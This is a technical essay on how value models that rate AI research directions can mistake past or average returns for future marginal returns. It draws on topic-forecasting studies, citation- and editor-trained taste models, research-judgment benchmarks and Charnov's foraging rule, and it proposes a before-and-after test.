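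Poor execution can make the error much larger. One ResearchGym task was to improve how an AI system learns by replaying past experience. The published method, which generates artificial experiences for the system to learn from, scored about 4,102, and the best older method scored 3,395. Given a hint describing the published method, the agent understood the idea, but its generator never produced any data, and it scored 71. A value model trained on that run could learn to rate the published method as almost worthless, even though it was the best one known.

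Open-ended research can produce similar records even when nothing breaks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer them. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but tested them on small hand-built or synthetic datasets and treated the negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with more than half of their $3,000 model budget unspent. The authors rejected both agents' papers. These are only two cases, but a value model trained on such logs would learn to avoid directions that experienced researchers had thought worth months of work.

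More records of the same kind would not correct the error, since they would repeat the same bad choices. It would help to record whether each experiment tested its idea properly, so that a crashed program does not count as evidence against the idea. Whenever progress flattens, developers could also repeat Tan and colleagues' test by restarting a few agents from the best solution, without memory of the earlier attempts. If these agents make progress, the failures recorded during the plateau are weak evidence against the direction and should count for less in training. If they stall too, the direction is more likely to be exhausted, but a different model or a human expert should try it before the value model is trained to rate it as unpromising.

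## Forecasting the rise and decline of research topics

Researchers rarely publish a log of every experiment, but they publish millions of papers a year, and forecasters use those papers to predict which topics will grow. If forecasters could also predict when a topic will run out of discoveries, a value model could use their forecasts to give less weight to that topic's past successes.

### Turning papers into forecasts

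A forecaster first has to decide which papers belong to the same topic. One method groups papers that cite each other. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) sorted 43 million papers this way into about 105,000 clusters, each meant to represent researchers working on one problem. Another method groups papers by shared terms, so every paper with "graphene" in its title or abstract counts toward the graphene topic.

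The forecaster then counts each topic's papers, authors and citations by year, fits a model to the early years and extends it into the future. Raw counts can mislead. A topic that grows from 100 papers to 110 while all of science grows by 20% is shrinking as a share of the literature, so Klavans and colleagues tracked each topic's share of all papers. Duplicate records can also look like sudden growth. Sui, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics*, found that duplicates made up 4.5% of their records but 83% of the apparent bursts of activity.

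### Ideas that spread like infections

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, adapted a model of epidemics. It divides *N* researchers into those who might take up a topic (*S*, for susceptible), those who are learning it but have not yet published on it (*E*, exposed), those who are publishing on it (*I*, infected) and those who have left it (*R*, recovered). Apart from a term for repeated contacts, which was small in most fields, the equations are

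change in *S* = Λ*N* − β*SI*/*N*

change in *E* = β*SI*/*N* − κ*E*

change in *I* = κ*E* − γ*I*

change in *R* = γ*I*

Here Λ is the rate at which new people arrive, β measures how effectively active researchers recruit others, 1/κ is the average training time and 1/γ is the average time a researcher stays active. This β is unrelated to depletion. The ratio β/γ, called R₀, is the number of people each active researcher recruits when nearly everyone is still susceptible. For cosmic strings, hypothetical defects left over from the early universe, R₀ was about 2.6.

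In this model, the number of people learning or working on a topic falls once the susceptible share of the population drops below 1/R₀, or about 39% for cosmic strings. The topic declines because it runs out of recruits, and the equations don't include the supply of discoveries.

The model closely fitted the growth of six fields, but that is weak evidence that it can forecast. It has nine adjustable parameters, and Bettencourt and colleagues did not test it on later years held back from the fitting or compare it with a simpler model. They also fitted the cumulative number of authors, which cannot fall even if everyone leaves the field. They did predict that growth would begin to level off within five to ten years in quantum computing and within about a decade in carbon nanotubes.

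Some epidemic models cannot forecast decline. *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* (2009) follows research on kinesin, a protein that moves cargo inside cells, but its model has no recovered group for disciplines that stop working on the topic, so the number working on it can only rise. New topics are also hard to forecast because they are so small that a few people joining or leaving can change their course. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, recommend models with random variation for such cases.

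Bettencourt and colleagues also found a simple relationship between output and new authors:

new papers per year = constant × (new authors per year)^α

If α is above 1, the number of papers grows faster than the number of new authors. Doubling the number of new authors corresponds to 2.5 times as many papers at the α for carbon nanotubes, but only 1.7 times as many at the α for prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease.

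| Field | R₀ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 64 | 1.28 |
| Cosmic strings | 2.6 | 1.13 |
| Prions | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 9.7 | 1.32 |
| Quantum computing | 3.2 | 1.37 |

They interpret an α below 1 as a typical sign that opportunities are shrinking, because each paper takes more people. Bird flu research doesn't fit this interpretation well, since its α was below 1 although the field was young, growing fast and showing no sign of leveling off. Larger teams could also lower α by adding more new authors per paper, even if discoveries were no harder to make.

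### Indicators of emerging topics

Other forecasters look for measurable signs that a topic is about to grow. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, define an emerging technology as one that is radically novel, fast-growing and coherent, with a potentially large but uncertain impact. They criticize many studies for measuring emergence without defining it.

In *Identifying emerging topics in science and technology*, Small, Boyack and Klavans (2014) looked for new, fast-growing clusters of papers. They grouped the papers once by direct citations and once by how often later papers cited them together, and gave high scores to clusters that looked new in both groupings. The 25 highest-scoring clusters in each year from 2007 to 2010 yielded 71 different topics, including iron-based superconductors and cloud computing.

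These topics were already emerging, so the list is closer to early detection than to a forecast. On average, a topic made the list 2.3 years after its most cited paper or the outside event that set it off. There is no agreed list of emerging topics to check it against, so the same researchers examined whether winners of major scientific awards had worked on high-scoring topics. *Validating emerging topics in science and technology* (2013) reports that recent winners had done so more often than similar authors, but that the evidence was inconclusive.

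Klavans and colleagues made testable forecasts of which topics' share of all papers would grow by more than 8% a year, measured from the topic's previous peak to three years after the forecast. Their predictive score combined the time since the peak, the age of the topic's papers, any recent shift toward citing newer work, and the number of papers in leading journals.

They used a benchmark from an earlier US intelligence program, which required that at least a third of the chosen topics grow this fast and that the choices include at least half of all topics that do. The method met the benchmark in six of nine broad fields. In computing, 43% of its choices for 2014 were correct, although only 5% of all computing topics grew that fast. In a group of fields that included politics, law and economics, only 20% were correct. The test slightly favored the method, because the number of choices depended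 on how many topics later grew.

Time since a topic's peak strongly predicted its growth by itself. Among topics with at least 20 papers in 2013, 18% of those at their peak that year grew exceptionally fast, compared with 0.03% of those more than five years past it. Relying on this pattern makes sense for most topics, but it would lead a forecaster to dismiss an old topic that a new instrument was about to revive.

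### Predicting links between concepts

Machine-learning models often represent a field as a network in which each concept is a point. A paper that mentions two concepts together adds a link between them, and the model predicts which missing links will appear.

In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022), Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues built a network of about 64,000 AI concepts from 143,000 papers. They compared ten methods for forecasting new links one, three and five years ahead. They scored each method by *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen pair that does form a link above one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best methods reached 0.93.

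A popular pair of concepts isn't necessarily important, so Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, tried to predict citations. They trained a model on concept pairs in physics that no paper had combined by 2016, using citations up to 2019. They then used it to predict which pairs still uncombined in 2019 would be highly cited by 2022. The model had an AUC of 0.95 for identifying pairs that would receive at least 100 citations.

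Most of this success came from predicting which pairs researchers would study at all. When Gu and Krenn took only pairs that researchers later combined, and tested how well the model separated those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer, the AUC fell to about 0.67. The model was also less accurate when forecasting further ahead.

A model with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. At one setting, the model caught 83% of the pairs that would earn at least 10 citations and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The average pair earned only 0.029 citations, so fewer than 3 in 1,000 can have reached 10. More than 97% of the flagged pairs would therefore have been false alarms. But the pairs at the very top of the ranking earned over 1,000 times as many citations as average.

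Newer work uses language models to extract the concepts. Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* to suggest research directions, which experts then assessed. *Bridging Concepts* (2026) uses several AI agents that reason over a concept network to predict high-impact research.

Sui and colleagues (November 2026) report the most thorough test of the recent models. They used a language model to read 1.1 million power engineering papers and label each concept as a problem, method, object, setting or metric. Another model then ranked about two million pairs of concepts that were still unlinked in December 2019, each consisting of a method and either a problem or an object. The table shows how many of the 100 top-ranked pairs were linked within two years. The simpler rule ranks pairs by how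 many neighbors the two concepts share in the network.

| Candidate pairs | Model | Simpler rule | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unlinked pairs | 72% | 23% | 1.75% |
| Pairs no earlier paper had mentioned together | 50% | 15% | 1.02% |

The model had a much smaller advantage in forecasting how fast concepts would grow over one to five years. It beat two well-tuned standard methods in 13 of 15 comparisons. The gap in growth between its top and bottom tenths of concepts was 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.27 for the better standard method.

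It also underestimated how large the fastest-growing new terms of the AI era would become, although it ranked them first. Sui and colleagues attribute the underestimate to growth unlike anything in the training data. Three planned corrections did not help.

### Attention can outlast discovery

All these models forecast attention, in the form of papers, authors or citations. Suppose the number of papers about a method doubles every year while the improvements run out:

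| Year | Papers | Total gain in accuracy points | Gain per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 80 | 2 | 0.025 |

A forecaster who saw the first three years could correctly predict 80 papers in the fourth and recommend the topic as one of the fastest-growing in the field, even though the gain per paper would have fallen by 95% by then.

Delays like this are likely because people need time to enter a field. In the six fields that Bettencourt and colleagues studied, the estimated training time ranged from 1.4 to 5 years, so many of this year's papers come from people who chose the topic when its prospects looked different. Cosmic strings once competed with cosmological inflation as an explanation of the universe's large-scale structure. By 2007, precise measurements favored inflation and fewer new authors were joining cosmic string research,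 but the field still gained hundreds of papers and authors every year.

Citations add a further delay, which is longest for some of the most valuable papers. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (Kedrick, Yang et al., 2025) studied papers that connect two concepts in a way that exposes a set of unexplored connections. One example is the 1994 paper that used DNA to solve a computing problem. Compared with other papers that made new connections, these gap-opening papers received fewer citations in their first five years but more over 20 years. A model that predicts three-year citations would tend to undervalue them.

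Attention is also a poor guide to topics that researchers neglect. Of the 200 new concept pairs that Sui and colleagues' model ranks as most likely, 82% join concepts from the same region of the field. If researchers stay too close to familiar topics, as biomedical researchers seem to, an accurate forecast of their work will have the same bias.

Klavans and colleagues acknowledge that they have no indicators of when a topic is about to mature or decline, and that they know little about why researchers leave a topic or stop joining it. Sui and colleagues do forecast declines, and expect power electronics and electrical machines to be among the areas that lose the most share by 2030. But a topic whose experiments are as productive as ever can still lose share because another topic has become more exciting.

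Choosing topics by their forecast growth could make booms and busts more common. Sui and colleagues simulated a field in which researchers shifted a fifth of their method use toward methods that were already growing. After ten years, nearly three times as many methods had boomed and then collapsed. But in versions of the simulation where the shift fed back into later growth, a weak preference for growing methods had the opposite effect.

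### Signals closer to payoff

A rise in the number of authors needed for each new result may signal depletion. Quantum computing offers some support for the reverse. Its α was 1.0 until about 1994, then rose to 1.37 after new algorithms and experiments opened up the field. However, Bettencourt and colleagues note that heavy funding and media attention may also explain such high values.

The larger problem is that the amount of progress in a paper varies. Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026), in *Growth of global science*, found that the number of papers per university researcher rose from 2.0 in 2000 to 3.3 in 2021, while papers per unit of spending stayed roughly level from about 2003. Neither trend suggests depletion, although economists who measure growth find that research productivity has fallen steeply. Researchers may have found more outlets for their work, or divided the same results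 among more papers.

A better signal would measure the effort needed to produce a result of a fixed size, such as a doubling of chip density or a year of life saved. By this measure, payoffs have fallen in chip research and, since the mid-1980s, in cancer trials, a decline that does not show up in counts of activity. But these histories do not show that the signal would have predicted the decline. Chips also remained worth improving for decades, even as each doubling took more effort.

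Kedrick and colleagues found that the share of papers that open new gaps has fallen since about 1930, but this decline may not be a useful signal for forecasting. The share also fell when they shuffled the concepts among papers at random, so much of the decline could come from the growing number of papers and links, regardless of the supply of good ideas.

Gain per experiment is the most direct signal, but it is hard to measure from published papers because they leave out most failures. AI agents can record every attempt, its cost and its result, so a laboratory that uses them could track the gain per experiment in each direction in real time. Such a record could still make a direction look exhausted when it isn't, as it would have when METR's agent stalled on NanoGPT while people were still finding improvements.

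## How AI models are trained to judge research ideas

A record of gains per experiment covers only what one laboratory has tried. Developers need many more examples to train a value model that can judge new ideas. Each example needs a *label*, the verdict the model learns to predict. Developers have mostly used four kinds of label, which become available at different times and reflect different periods.

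| Label | When it arrives | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Months to decades after publication | Attention from publication until the date of the count |
| Editorial decisions | When a journal accepts the paper | The journal's standards at that time |
| Measured results | When the experiment ends | The methods and tools of that time |
| Expert preferences | Within hours, before any experiment | What the experts currently believe |

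Labels that take longer to collect are often more informative, but they describe older ideas. To train a model on ten years of citations, developers have to use ideas that are at least ten years old, and similar ideas may now yield less because the field has already made the discoveries they led to. Developers can collect expert preferences without this delay, but experts can also be slow to notice that a direction has stopped producing useful results.

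### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which of two papers had received more citations. They started with 2.1 million preprints from before 2025 and paired them by subfield and approximate date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

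The model learns to judge papers through reinforcement learning. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one, without being told what makes a paper good. It does this eight times for each pair. A correct pick earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and training then makes the more successful attempts more likely.

The main test used 1,000 pairs with wider gaps. The citation counts in each pair differed by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and the difference between the two models' scores is small enough to be due to chance.

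Training raised the same model's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period. It also helped the model predict which conference submissions had received higher review scores, although the model had learned only from citations. The improvement persisted when both papers in a pair came from the same professor, so author fame does not seem to explain it.

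### What matching removes

Tong and colleagues had a good reason to match papers by time. A paper from 2010 has had 15 years to collect citations and one from 2024 has had only one or two, so a model trained on raw counts could learn that old papers are better. But matching also removes any real difference between periods. Suppose that

payoff = general level of the period × strength of the idea

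When both ideas come from the same period, the general level of payoffs multiplies both equally, so it doesn't affect which is larger. For example, two ideas from a field's early years might yield gains of 10 and 4 accuracy points, and two similar ideas from its later years gains of 1 and 0.4. Payoffs have fallen by 90%, but in both pairs the first idea is labeled as better. Fewer of the later pairs might clear a fixed minimum gap, such as the eight citations that Tong and colleagues required, but the model isn't trained on the pairs that developers discard.

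A model trained this way can learn to rank one year's ideas without learning whether they yield less than earlier ones. It doesn't estimate a success rate, so it can't overestimate it. But a laboratory also can't use it to decide whether the best available idea is worth its cost, or when to leave the field, because the model will rank one idea first even if all ten on a list are nearly worthless.

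A model's rankings of research directions can also go out of date, because some directions are exhausted sooner than others. A model whose training data covers a period when this happened could learn about the change from publication dates.

Tong and colleagues gave their model these dates when it compared papers. They used a smaller version of it to judge ideas while training another model to propose them. They gave this smaller version no dates and told it to assume that both ideas appeared at the same time, so it could not use dates to favor ideas suited to the present. Three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's about four times out of five, but nobody ran the proposed experiments.

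### Why one later year is a weak test

The result for 2025 is good evidence that the model's ranking skill lasted into the following year, but weak evidence about *drift*, a gradual change in how much ideas yield or in which ones yield the most.

The two papers in each 2025 pair came from the same month, so the test could not detect a general fall in citations. If every 2025 paper had received half as many citations, the right answer for each pair would have been the same.

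The test also allows very little time for a field to change. The training papers ran to the end of 2024, and all the test papers came out within the next 12 months. Even research productivity in the US economy, which has fallen steeply over the decades, falls by only about 5% a year.

A small decline in ranking skill would also be hard to detect. Tong and colleagues report 83.4% accuracy on 638 pairs from January to July and 81.4% on 194 pairs from September to December. With so few pairs, the true change could be anything from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about four.

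The citation counts date from July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. A paper that opens a new direction often takes longer than that to attract attention, so the test may underrate the ideas that matter most when an old direction is running out of useful results.

### Learning from experimental results

Models can also be trained to predict measured results, which are closer to what a laboratory wants to know. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 examples drawn from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. Each example contains a research goal in language processing and descriptions of two methods, without the results, and the model predicts which method scored higher. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of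 the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 and 25% for random guessing.

Mule and colleagues did not design this test to detect drift. They grouped the ideas on each leaderboard by publication year and split each group between training and testing, so both sets cover the same years.

However, they did not require the two methods in a pair to come from the same year, so the model could learn that newer methods usually win. On the easiest pairs, all but one of the trained versions were noticeably more accurate when the newer method was better. One version justified some of its choices by calling a method more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

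A model that favors newer methods will often correctly predict which of two methods scores higher on a leaderboard, because each method builds on earlier ones. But this can hide shrinking gains. Suppose the best score in four successive years is 80, 88, 91 and 92. The newest method wins every comparison, while the yearly gain falls from 8 points to 1. Training the model to predict the gain over the best earlier method would keep this information, which is lost when labels record only the winner.

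Mule and colleagues also tested their models on 705 pairs from outside language processing, all from 2024 or later. The best model's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7%, and other trained versions mostly scored between 46% and 49%. Drift might explain part of the drop, but the subject had changed too, and this set did not exclude pairs with nearly equal scores. GPT-5's accuracy also fell, to 46.0%, so the new pairs were probably harder.

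Still, the best model had lost its entire 16-point lead over GPT-5. At least some of what it had learned seems to apply only to the subject or years in its training data. Another version did better, scoring 67.5% on 1,750 pairs that a different team had assembled, so some of the skill transfers.

### Learning from editors

*Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, March 2026) reported that models trained on records of what each journal published, the "traces" of the title, judged research ideas better than both leading AI models and human experts. A later version, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), covers eight fields. The model reads a short description of an idea, without its results or authors, and predicts whether the journal that published it ranks as exceptional, strong, fair or limited.

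In management research, the best trained model placed 59.2% of 120 ideas in the right category. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right on 41.6% of the ideas where the vote was not tied, and 11 leading AI models averaged 31.1%. Guessing would score 25%. The comparison somewhat favors the trained models, because they had learned from thousands of examples of this exact classification and each idea received only about three expert votes.

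Training labels based on editorial decisions can hide depletion even when nobody matches papers by time. A leading journal tends to fill its pages every year, whether or not good discoveries have become scarcer. If the best ideas in a field became half as valuable, a model's training data could still contain as many ideas labeled "exceptional" as before.

The later version of the study includes the closest existing test of drift. The researchers trained one copy of a model on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and another on recent papers, then tested both on articles published after June 2025. The copy trained on recent papers was right 58.3% of the time, and the copy trained on older papers was right 46.7% of the time. The copy trained on older papers also predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often. The researchers attribute this to rising standards, as journals received more submissions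 and accepted a smaller share of them.

This resembles the error we would expect from a value model trained on a field's productive early years, although stiffer competition for journal space is not the same as a shortage of discoveries. The evidence is also thin, because the gap in accuracy amounts to 14 articles in one field. Differences between the two sets of training papers, such as their size, could explain some of the gap, but would less easily explain why the errors tended to be optimistic.

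The test could also understate drift. Both copies started from a language model released in 2025, whose training data presumably included a great deal of text written after 2020. A model trained only on earlier text might have done worse.

### Two tests of research judgment

TasteVal and a benchmark called TASTE have similar names but measure different skills. TasteVal tests how well a model designs successive experiments on a fixed problem, with up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the computing time that the model and the best human expert need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on this measure.

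That result applies to problems with a clear goal and quick feedback. On four of the eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring rule and the validation scores that models normally use to check their progress. Without this information, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. The experts had worked with the information. Four tasks are too few to be confident of the size of the effect.

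*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge research proposals before anyone has run the experiments. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about. Claude Fable 5 chose that researcher's preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal as that researcher 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

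Experts often disagree about which proposals are promising. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time when the count included judgments they were unsure of. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and 17% to someone misreading the proposal. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about techniques, but nobody carried out the proposals. A model could therefore match the experts perfectly by repeating their mistakes about which directions could still produce useful results.

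Doing well on one test does not imply doing well on the other. Claude Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best experts on the four TasteVal tasks under normal conditions, but it was close to chance on TASTE. In TasteVal, a model can correct a bad guess after one experiment, while in TASTE it has to predict people's opinions without seeing any results.

Neither benchmark tests the same value model before and after a field's easy discoveries are gone. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks on which the best achievable score is far above what experts reach, so there is plenty of room for progress throughout. Their data include some late-stage work, since 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. This suggests newer models can keep finding improvements for longer, but not that they can predict how small those improvements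 will be. TASTE's labels all come from one round of scoring, so they can't be used to compare an earlier period with a later one.

### A before-and-after test

A direct test would ask one value model about the same ideas before and after the easy discoveries are gone. A small AI research problem with a numerical score would suit this, since agents might use up most of the easy improvements in days. It could work as follows:

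1. Agents start from a simple solution and run several hundred experiments. Researchers train a value model on the descriptions and results, then stop training it.
2. Other agents keep improving the solution until progress nearly stops. Researchers restart some of them with empty memories, and ask human experts to try, to check that the easy improvements really are gone.
3. Researchers collect 200 new proposals, half written for the simple solution and half for the improved one.
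4. The value model ranks the proposals and estimates each one's chance of success and likely gain, once for each solution. Agents then try every proposal on both.

The agents should try even the proposals that the model ranks last, because otherwise nobody would discover which good ideas it had rejected. Kanke has shown that this is practical. In that study, separate agents attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, and a fresh machine repeated each evaluation.

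Suppose 60 of the 200 proposals improve the simple solution, but only 15 improve the better one. A value model that reads only the proposals has to give the same forecasts both times. If it predicts an average success rate of 30%, its forecast will be correct for the simple solution but four times the actual rate of 7.5% for the better one. Its ranking of the proposals could be equally good in both cases, so a test that compared only ideas from the same period would miss the error.

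Researchers could then give the value model a description of the current solution and the latest results. If its average forecast for the improved solution fell to around 7.5%, the model had lacked information and would not need retraining. If the forecast stayed near 30%, they could try recalibrating the model to the recent success rate.

Training a second value model on an equal number of late experiments would also help. If that model forecast the late results just as badly, the early training period would not be the cause, and late successes might simply be hard to predict. Including several research directions that run out at different speeds would show whether the first model still rated the direction with the best early record highest.

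The test need not be expensive. Kanke limited each experiment to 45 minutes on one chip, and 400 trials of that length would take 300 hours. If computing costs $2.50 an hour, as Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the trials would cost $750 per problem, plus the cost of the AI agents and the earlier experiments. Researchers should repeat the test on several problems in case one is unusual.

Researchers could also test for the opposite error by giving the agents a new tool, such as a much better dataset, and retrying the 200 proposals. A value model trained on the late experiments might now predict too few successes.

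A few days of work on a small problem may be a poor substitute for decades of work in a whole field. Researchers could instead train a value model on a field's papers from before 1990, for example, and test it on those from after 2010. But published papers omit most failures, and current language models have already been trained on text about the later discoveries. A fair historical test would need a language model trained only on text from before 1990, and records of failed experiments.

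## Average and marginal returns to a research direction

A value model can misjudge a direction even when its training data include the latest results, because it may learn the direction's average return instead of its marginal return. The *average return* is the total payoff so far divided by the total effort so far. The *marginal return* is the expected payoff from the next unit of effort. A laboratory choosing its next experiment needs to know the marginal return, but the average is easier to learn from past records.

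### When the better record belongs to the worse choice

Suppose four experiments in direction A have gained 10, 5, 2 and 1 accuracy points, and four in direction B have gained 3 points each. The average returns are

A: (10 + 5 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 4.5

B: (3 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 4 = 3

A has the higher average gain, but its gains have roughly halved with each experiment, so its next one will probably gain about 0.5. B's next experiment will probably gain about 3, so B is the better choice.

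A value model whose only input is an experiment's research direction will choose A. Developers often train models to minimize squared error, and for four records with the same input, the prediction that does this is the mean of their gains. The model therefore predicts 4.5 for A. It can't learn that the gains are shrinking unless the records show the order of the experiments.

New results correct this error slowly. If A's gains keep halving and the laboratory always picks the direction with the higher average, it will run three more experiments in A before A's average drops below 3. Those three experiments will gain less than one point in total, while three in B would have gained nine. The error lasts longer when the early success is larger. After 19 experiments, a direction that gained 60 points in the first and nothing afterward would still have a higher average than B.

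Averages work well for B because its payoff isn't changing. If chance affected its results, the mean of all four would be a better guide than the latest one. An average is a poor guide when the payoff fell during the period it covers.

### An AI agent's record of 42 experiments

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) provides an unusually complete record of falling returns. A single AI agent ran about 100 experiments, one after another, to design an image-recognition model. Most models of this type learn which parts of an image are relevant to each other, but this one had to compare *channels*, each of which records where one kind of visual feature appears. The agent therefore couldn't rely on standard recipes.

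For each experiment, the agent read its log, proposed one change, wrote down its reasons, edited the model and started a training run. If the new version was more accurate than the best so far, the agent kept the change and built on it. Otherwise it reversed the change. The project took about ten weeks and 2,400 hours of chip time.

People shaped the work, though they did not choose the experiments. They wrote the research brief, fixed reliability problems, gave the agent new tools, moved it to larger models and harder sets of images, and decided when to stop. During one plateau they told it to favor structural changes over adjusting settings. Later they required bold proposals and listed five possible directions, and the agent then tried versions of all five.

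The first 42 experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, and raised accuracy from 69.67% to 95.10%. Safdar and Saadeldin divide them into three stages. The last column, calculated from their list of results, shows the total gain divided by the number of experiments, including failed ones.

| Experiments | Successes | Points per success | Points per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
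| 1–6 | 4 of 6 | 5.71 | 3.81 |
| 7–13 | 5 of 7 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 14–42 | 6 of 29 | 0.17 | 0.034 |
| All 42 | 15 of 42 | 1.70 | 0.61 |

A value model that had learned the average return would predict a gain of 0.61 points from the next experiment. That is about 18 times the average gain per experiment in the last stage, and even the last stage's figure may be too high. The stage's final 12 experiments all failed, and three of its six successes gained 0.04 points or less, which is at most four more correct answers on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every successful run, so some of these gains may have been luck.

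Most of the 18-fold gap comes from one experiment. The agent's first change gained 21.41 points by adding a standard component that the starting model lacked. The other 41 experiments averaged 0.098 points, about three times the yield of the last stage, so the average would still have been misleading without the first success, but much less so.

The early part of the decline would not have shown up in success rates. Between the first stage and the second, the gain per experiment fell 17-fold, while the share of experiments that succeeded rose slightly, from 67% to 71%.

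Progress resumed after the agent gained access to research papers and permission to change the model's code more freely. Over the next 21 recorded experiments, accuracy rose to 96.59%, gaining 0.071 points per experiment, about twice the rate of the previous stage. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the range of actions open to an agent matters most for its long-run productivity.

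That is a strong conclusion to draw from one run of one agent on one problem. The team also rewrote the agent's instructions at the same time, telling it to base proposals on earlier research and encouraging it to try new mechanisms. Nobody can tell which change helped, or whether the agent would have left the plateau without either. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge both problems.

In a later phase, with a larger set of images, the agent found a small improvement and then tried five narrow variations on it, all of which failed. Its notes repeatedly described the plateau and included the advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family," but on the next turn it proposed another variation. When it finally tried something different, that failed too, and the team ended the project.

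The agent's own conservatism probably contributed to the plateau, as it often does. The keep-or-discard rule made this worse because the agent could never accept a temporary loss or combine two changes that had each failed alone. The procedure also had no rule for how low the marginal return had to fall before the agent should leave a direction.

### When to leave

The biologist Eric Charnov proposed such a rule for feeding animals in 1976. A bird in a berry bush finds food quickly at first, then more slowly as it strips the branches. Charnov showed that it should leave when its rate of finding food in that bush falls to the average rate for the whole area. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, write this as

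*r*(*t*) = *ρ*\*

where *r*(*t*) is the current rate after time *t* in the bush and *ρ*\* (rho) is the best average rate the bird can achieve, with travel time between bushes included.

The rule compares the marginal return from the current bush with the average return elsewhere. That bush's average return doesn't matter, because the bird keeps what it has already eaten whether it stays or leaves.

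Suppose every new research direction yields 10, 5, 2 and 1 points in its first four experiments. Moving to a new direction takes time because researchers have to learn the methods and set up equipment. The table shows the long-run payoff for a laboratory that always moves after the same number of experiments. One unit of time is the length of one experiment.

| Experiments before moving | Total payoff | Payoff per unit of time if a move takes 2 units | Payoff per unit of time if a move takes 10 units |
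|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.33 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 15 | **3.75** | 1.25 |
| 3 | 17 | 3.40 | **1.31** |
| 4 | 18 | 3.00 | 1.29 |

If a move takes two units, the laboratory does best by leaving after two experiments. Charnov's rule gives the same answer, since the second experiment's 5 points exceed the long-run average of 3.75 and the third's 2 points do not. When moving takes longer, it makes sense to stay longer in a declining direction. If a move takes ten units, for example, a third experiment becomes worthwhile.

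Applying the rule is slightly circular, because the best average depends on when the laboratory leaves. Scholey and colleagues solve this by guessing an average, working out when to leave, calculating the resulting average, and repeating until the guessed and calculated averages agree. In the example with short moves, a first guess of 3 means leaving after two experiments, which gives an average of 3.75, and repeating the calculation with 3.75 gives the same result.

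To apply the rule, a value model has to estimate:

- the payoff of the next experiment in the current direction;
- the average payoff per unit of time from moving to other directions;
- the time or money that a move would cost.

*Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* applied Charnov's rule to an apple-picking game. It estimated the next harvest by multiplying the last one by the tree's rate of depletion. For direction A, the same method gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Research results are too irregular for this method. A failed experiment yields 0, so the estimate for the next one would also be 0, and the laboratory would abandon every direction at its first failure.

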